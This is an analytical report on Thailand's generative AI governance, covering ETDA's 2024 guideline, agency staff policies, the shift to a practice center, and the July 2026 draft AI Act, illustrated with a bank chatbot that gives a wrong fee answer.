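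Staff must tell their supervisor when and how they use generative AI, check the content before using or publishing it, and report errors immediately. Where appropriate, they should also add a sentence to the content saying that generative AI assisted with it. The template does not define when this label is appropriate, though a press release first drafted by AI probably needs one and a corrected spelling mistake does not. The organization must train staff at least once every fiscal year, though it may change the frequency. Anyone who breaks the policy may face discipline under the organization's regulations or their contract, as well as any legal penalty.

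Much of this makes AIGC's suggestions mandatory. The guideline gives checking output and reporting errors as examples of duties an organization might assign, while the template requires them of every user. The template does not carry over the idea of matching oversight to risk. It asks for stricter checks on legal, financial and sensitive content, but it has no tiers like Siam University's. It also lacks some of the contents that Tilleke & Gibbins recommend, namely criteria for judging suppliers, different access levels for different roles, and a date for reviewing the policy itself.

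### From voluntary advice to binding staff rules

At least two state bodies have issued policies that closely follow the template. Neither appears to credit it, so the evidence that they used it is the shared wording. It is not known how many others have done the same.

The National Statistical Office's *นโยบายการใช้ปัญญาประดิษฐ์* matches the template more closely. The director signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect immediately. It lists the same seven uses in the same order, the same eight prohibitions and the same threat of discipline, and its reference list contains only AIGC's guideline. The office named its Chief Data Officer as the approver, a role the template leaves blank. It also added definitions from the government's data rules and a requirement to review the policy at least once a year, which fills one of the template's gaps.

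The approval rule could be awkward for the National Statistical Office. It covers internal, classified and personal data, and a statistical office handles little else before publication. An analyst who wants help cleaning a file of household survey answers needs the Chief Data Officer's approval. On a strict reading, so does a colleague who wants to summarise an internal memo, although drafting documents is a permitted use. If the office enforces the rule in full, the Chief Data Officer will face a backlog of requests, and staff may be tempted to go back to using public tools secretly. A standing approval for routine types of data and a secure tool would avoid most of these problems.

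The Department of Rail Transport's *นโยบายและแนวทางการใช้เทคโนโลยี Generative AI* (2026) keeps the eight prohibitions, the yearly training and the discipline clause. It adds an AI strategy, rules for each stage of a system's life, and a nine-member AI governance council that includes the heads of the legal and internal audit units, so it has all three parts of AIGC's executive framework. An "AI Officer" is to advise staff and check their use of AI from time to time, partly to stop them from putting official data into public tools without realizing the danger.

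The Department of Rail Transport is more lenient, however, on confidential data. Staff must still use a tool that it has designated, but they don't need anyone's approval. This makes the designation very important, but the policy also lists example applications, including ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, and an employee could easily mistake that list for permission to upload a confidential contract. The department could prevent this by stating next to each tool what kinds of data staff may enter.

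Both policies bind people whom the guideline does not. If an employee of the statistical office had pasted survey answers into an unapproved chatbot in 2025, AIGC's advice alone would not have been grounds to punish her, though the PDPA and the office's other rules still applied. After 7 May 2026, the same act also breaches an order from her employer and can lead to disciplinary proceedings. The order is binding because the director has authority over staff. Contracts can bind contractors in a similar way, as the rail department's policy expressly provides.

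An agency head who signs such a policy can also amend or withdraw it, and no outside body checks whether the agency keeps its promises on training and review. The duties are mainly ones that staff owe their employer. A household whose survey answers leak can rely on the PDPA, but the office's AI policy gives it no separate right to complain or claim compensation.

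## The guideline's place in Thai soft law and the draft AI Act

The *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* is part of a larger scheme in which ETDA gives general advice and leaves each industry's rules to its regulator. ETDA has also been trying since 2022 to give the scheme a legal basis.

### Three tiers of governance

In mid-2025, Sak Segkhoonthod, the ETDA adviser credited first among the guideline's authors, described the scheme's three tiers (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025, *An intelligent approach to AI governance*). At the international level, Thailand cooperates with other countries and draws on shared principles such as Unesco's. At the second tier, sector regulators govern AI in their own fields, and they would be responsible for high-risk applications, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*. The third tier is practical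 help for organizations, for which ETDA planned up to 50 guidelines and tools.

The 2024 guideline belongs to the third tier, which explains why it is so general. AIGC wrote it for banks, hospitals and ministries, and could leave the details to regulators who know those fields. In PostToday's examples of such details, a lender that uses AI to approve loans needs records that let someone trace a biased decision, a hospital needs people to supervise every stage, and an online shop should avoid sorting its customers by sensitive characteristics.

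The scheme works only if the second tier exists. An organization whose regulator has issued no guidance has only the general handbook, and 50 general documents would not fill that gap. They could make things harder for a small firm, which would first have to find out which ones applied to it.

Education is one area where sector guidance can add to the 2024 guideline. In July 2026, ETDA was gathering views for a framework on AI governance and ethics in Thai education, according to Bangkokbiznews' *ETDA ผนึก 4 พันธมิตร* (2026). Its partners were the Office of the Basic Education Commission, which runs state schools, the national institute for science teaching, UNICEF Thailand and Silpakorn University. They intend to put the learner at the centre, whereas the guideline's essay-marking example gives no role to the pupil who receives the mark. The commission can also give instructions to its schools,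 which AIGC cannot.

The privacy regulator is in an even stronger position, although it covers every sector. Thienchai Na Nakorn, who chairs the Personal Data Protection Committee, told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the committee was preparing guidance on AI for release later in 2026. A company would be unwise to ignore that guidance, because it will indicate how the committee interprets the PDPA, a law that carries fines.

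### From writing guidance to testing systems

In 2026 ETDA began turning AIGC into the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC). *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026), a press release on ETDA's five-day conference that summer, sums up the change with the slogan "Practice over Policy". The change was still under way in August, when Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) listed it among ETDA's plans for 2027, along with impact assessment, risk testing and training.

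PostToday lists four tasks for the new center: developing guidance and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training people, and advising organizations. Monitoring is the main addition to AIGC's old missions, and the list still does not include inspection or punishment.

The most useful new tool may be the Thai AI EIA Playbook, which adapts Unesco's method of ethical impact assessment. According to the conference press release, an organization using it defines the system's purpose, identifies the people it affects, assesses the risks, and decides on safeguards before launch. It then names who is responsible and follows up once the system is running. This gives beginners a sequence of steps, which the nine unranked measures in the 2024 guideline do not. It also makes the organization consider people outside it. An employer applying these steps to the HR chatbot would have to list the employees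 whose appraisals the chatbot could reveal, and would probably notice the danger before an employee reported it.

The center also promotes red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. At the conference, TB-CERT, the Thai banks' cybersecurity body, noted that financial firms already use AI to verify identities, detect unusual transactions and run chatbots, and argued that they need common security standards. If a bank's chatbot can look up accounts, a tester would try to get another customer's balance from it. The bank would learn much more about its chatbot from repeated failed attempts than from a policy forbidding such disclosures.

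PostToday also reports a self-assessment tool called the AI Readiness Scan and plans for a "governance sandbox". ETDA eventually wants AIGPC to become a Unesco Category 2 Center, an institute that works under Unesco's auspices but isn't part of it. According to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice*, the application process should last until early 2028. All these tools remain voluntary, so organizations can choose not to test a chatbot they suspect would fail.

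### Four years of drafting

Thailand started with two draft laws, one to regulate services that use AI and another to promote AI innovation. Kosada Law, a legal blog, attributes the first, a royal decree, to the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission, and the second, an act, to ETDA.

ETDA merged the two into draft principles and consulted on them from 9 May to 23 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The agency's stated aim was to balance public rights against innovation while governing high-risk uses, as Tortermvasana (2025) reported in *Comments sought for principles of AI draft*. AustCham Thailand's *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* explains that providers of high-risk AI would have had to manage risk under a recognized standard, such as NIST's framework. Failing to meet the standard would not in itself have been a violation, but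 a provider could have been liable if harm resulted.

ETDA planned to send the principles to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. A year later, it was instead consulting the public again, this time on a full bill. Digital Policy Alert and two law firms, Baker McKenzie (2026) and Rajah & Tann, date the second consultation from 9 July to 14 August 2026. In *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), Tilleke & Gibbins gives 2 July as the release date and expects a hearing of about 30 days. The text may have circulated for a week before the formal consultation opened.

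Rajah & Tann's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) explains that ETDA must still review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the draft. The ministry then asks the cabinet to approve the draft in principle before it enters the ordinary legislative process. The firm reports that the law is generally expected to take 6 to 24 months to come into force. Counted from the end of the consultation, that means between February 2027 and August 2028.

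The cabinet does not seem to have approved the AI bill by the autumn. On 20 October 2026 it reviewed 39 bills it had already approved. Bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ 'ร่างกฎหมาย' 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) names all seven that had not yet reached parliament, and the AI bill is not among them. The newspaper names only some of the 32 bills already in parliament, but the AI bill could hardly have reached parliament within ten weeks of the consultation. In mid-November, PostToday still described it as a draft that ETDA was pushing forward.

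### What the bill would require

The draft AI Act classifies AI systems by risk, partly following the European Union's AI Act. Baker McKenzie identifies four categories: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, systems that need a licence, and systems subject to transparency duties.

The bill would ban AI that manipulates people with subliminal techniques and AI that causes broad, unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee could add other serious risks to the list. High-risk systems are those that a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Another decree could require notification, registration or a licence before certain systems are used. The transparency category covers deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI.

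Tilleke & Gibbins' list of high-risk fields does not include finance or employment. Kosada Law notes that the EU law treats credit scoring and the screening of job applicants as high-risk. In Thailand, a tool that rejects loan applications or ranks candidates might escape the strictest duties, although it can harm a person more than a system that schedules buses.

Providers, who supply a system, must make high-risk AI fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. Deployers, who use a system, must manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, put capable people in charge of oversight, limit the damage from incidents and keep logs for at least six months. They must also notify the authorities of unforeseen risks.

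These roles do not match the guideline's three kinds of user. An adopter would normally be a deployer, and a maker such as the fund management company would probably be both provider and deployer. A customizer is harder to place. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a bought model to read patients' notes would need to know whether changing the product gives it the provider's duties.

The bill would also cover companies that the guideline does not advise. It would apply to AI that affects people in Thailand even if the provider is abroad, and a foreign provider serving Thai users would need a local coordinator or representative. For some types of AI, that representative may need full authority to act for the provider, with no limit on liability.

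The bill is much tougher on compensation than the 2025 principles. Liability for harm would be joint and strict, so several parties could be responsible for the same loss and the victim would not have to prove intent or negligence. Tilleke & Gibbins lists only three defences: force majeure, the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. A company could not avoid liability by showing that it had followed every recommendation in the guideline.

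The regulator could order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures. With the minister's approval, it could ask a court to suspend a service or order a recall, or to have internet companies block the system if a provider still refused to comply. Administrative fines would range from one million to five million baht. The maximum, about $150,000, equals the highest administrative fine under the PDPA and would be a minor expense for a large bank, which would lose far more if a court ordered it to switch off its systems.

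Rajah & Tann describe the draft Act as "largely principles-based", with no single regulator and little detail on what counts as an adequate preventive measure. MLex reports that the bill leaves many key obligations to later decrees and guidance. The guideline is just as vague about acceptable risk, but the uncertainty matters more in a law because a company that guesses wrong can be fined.

| Duty | The guideline (2024) | Draft AI Act (July 2026) |
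|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each organization weighs likelihood and impact by its own method | Deployers of high-risk AI must run a risk management system; developers of image, audio and video generators must assess and reduce risks |
| Human oversight | Organizations match oversight to risk and potential harm | High-risk AI must allow meaningful human control, and deployers must assign capable staff |
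| Data | Organizations check accuracy, protect privacy and control access | The national committee may require processing in Thailand for services of national importance, and set contract terms for suppliers to the state and critical infrastructure |
| Disclosure | The 2023 executive guideline recommends telling people when they are dealing with AI | Generated images, audio and video must carry machine-readable marks; people who publish AI content on certain subjects, such as elections or medicines, must disclose it |
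| Sanctions | None | Correction orders, fines, and court-ordered suspension, recall or blocking |
| Compensation | None beyond existing law | Joint and strict liability for harm |

The guideline and the draft AI Act hardly overlap on data. The guideline deals with whether data is accurate and who can see it, while the bill deals more with where suppliers process it and on what terms. An organization would therefore still need the guideline's advice and the PDPA after the bill became law.

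The bill would also let the regulator issue guidelines on risk in 13 areas, including bias, cybersecurity, human oversight and complaint handling. Companies that follow recognized best practices could gain an advantage when they apply for investment incentives. AIGC's nine measures could easily be adapted for both the guidelines and the best practices.

### A bank chatbot under both texts

Suppose a Thai bank builds a chatbot on a foreign company's model and uses RAG to supply it with the bank's loan terms. A customer asks whether she can pay off her car loan early without a fee. The chatbot incorrectly answers that the fee is waived, she pays off the loan, and the bank charges her a fee of 20,000 baht.

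Under the guideline, the bank is a customizer. AIGC recommends that it assess the supplier, test the chatbot before launch, collect customers' feedback and match oversight to the possible harm. If the bank did this carefully, it would conclude that questions about fees need approved wording or a member of staff, and the customer would not have read the false answer. AIGC would not penalize the bank for being careless. The customer could complain to the bank or use existing law, but if she sued for a wrongful act, she would generally have to prove the bank was at fault.

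Under the draft AI Act, the chatbot would probably not be high-risk, since finance is not among the listed fields. It would fall under the transparency duties, so the bank would presumably have to tell the customer that she was talking to a machine, though this would not make the answer correct. The foreign supplier would need a local representative, and if the bank counts as critical infrastructure, the committee could dictate parts of its contract with the supplier.

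Strict liability would help the customer most, if it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. She would not have to show that the bank tested the chatbot badly, which she could hardly know, but she would still have to show that the false answer caused her loss. The bank might reply that her loan contract stated the fee and that she failed to read it, which could count as her own omission. The outcome would then depend largely on whether a court thinks customers are entitled to believe a bank's chatbot.

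She would also need evidence of what the chatbot told her. The six-month logging duty applies to high-risk systems, so this bank might lawfully have deleted the conversation. Unless she took a screenshot, she could be entitled to compensation but unable to prove her claim. Extending the logging duty to any chatbot that answers customers' questions about money would fix this at little cost.

### Guidance or law

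Guidance is faster to issue than legislation. AIGC published its executive guideline in 2023 and the generative AI guideline in 2024, while the proposed AI law went through two drafts, a merger and two consultations without reaching parliament. In November 2024, managers deciding whether staff could use ChatGPT had an official text to consult.

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's Securities and Exchange Commission, argues in PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026) that Thailand should set a framework but need not rush into strict legislation like the EU's. He says that defining AI too broadly in law would burden harmless systems, and defining it too narrowly would miss dangerous ones. He prefers Singapore's approach, which relies on practical guidance that organizations can adapt. For urgent problems, such as scams with faked voices or discrimination in hiring, he would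 use existing laws. He also wants companies, academics and civil society to help review the rules regularly.

The 2024 guideline partly supports his point, since AIGC could update it to cover agents without waiting for parliament. But flexible rules are better than rigid ones only if someone revises them, and AIGC has not visibly made that update in more than two years.

Guidance also lets an agency learn before it legislates. ETDA's conference press release describes a cycle in which impact assessments, red teaming and actual failures inform its policies and tools. This is a good reason to begin with voluntary rules, but ETDA would need to hear about the failures. The guideline does not require companies to report them, and companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing ones.

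The available figures mostly measure adoption, so it is hard to tell from them whether the voluntary approach has worked. Xinhua's *Thailand expects AI industry to reach 12.2 bln USD by 2030* (2026) cites a state research center's finding that 53.7% of Thai organizations use AI in 2026, three times the share in 2024. PostToday reports that 88% of organizations worldwide use AI and that only 8% of those have a full governance framework, but it gives no source for either number, and neither is specific to Thailand. Because AI use has grown, far more Thai organizations need internal rules now than when AIGC wrote its guideline.

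In mid-2025 Sak acknowledged that Thailand had so far relied on soft law and said it needed legislation to deal efficiently with the technology's effects. His view carries some weight because he helped write the soft law. In the bank's case, voluntary guidance imposes no sanction on the careless bank and gives the customer no new remedy. Such guidance mostly influences organizations that already want to behave well, and it cannot compel a foreign supplier to follow it.

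Thienchai's position lies between Pachara's and Sak's. He urges organizations to improve their AI governance now, because the PDPA already provides an enforceable framework for AI that processes personal data. The PDPA applies to the HR chatbot that reveals an appraisal, but it does not help much with the invented fee waiver, where the harm comes from a false statement about the bank's own product. Existing law therefore handles leaks and fraud better than confabulation, and the case for a new statute is strongest where an AI system misleads someone but no one has misused their data or intended to deceive them.
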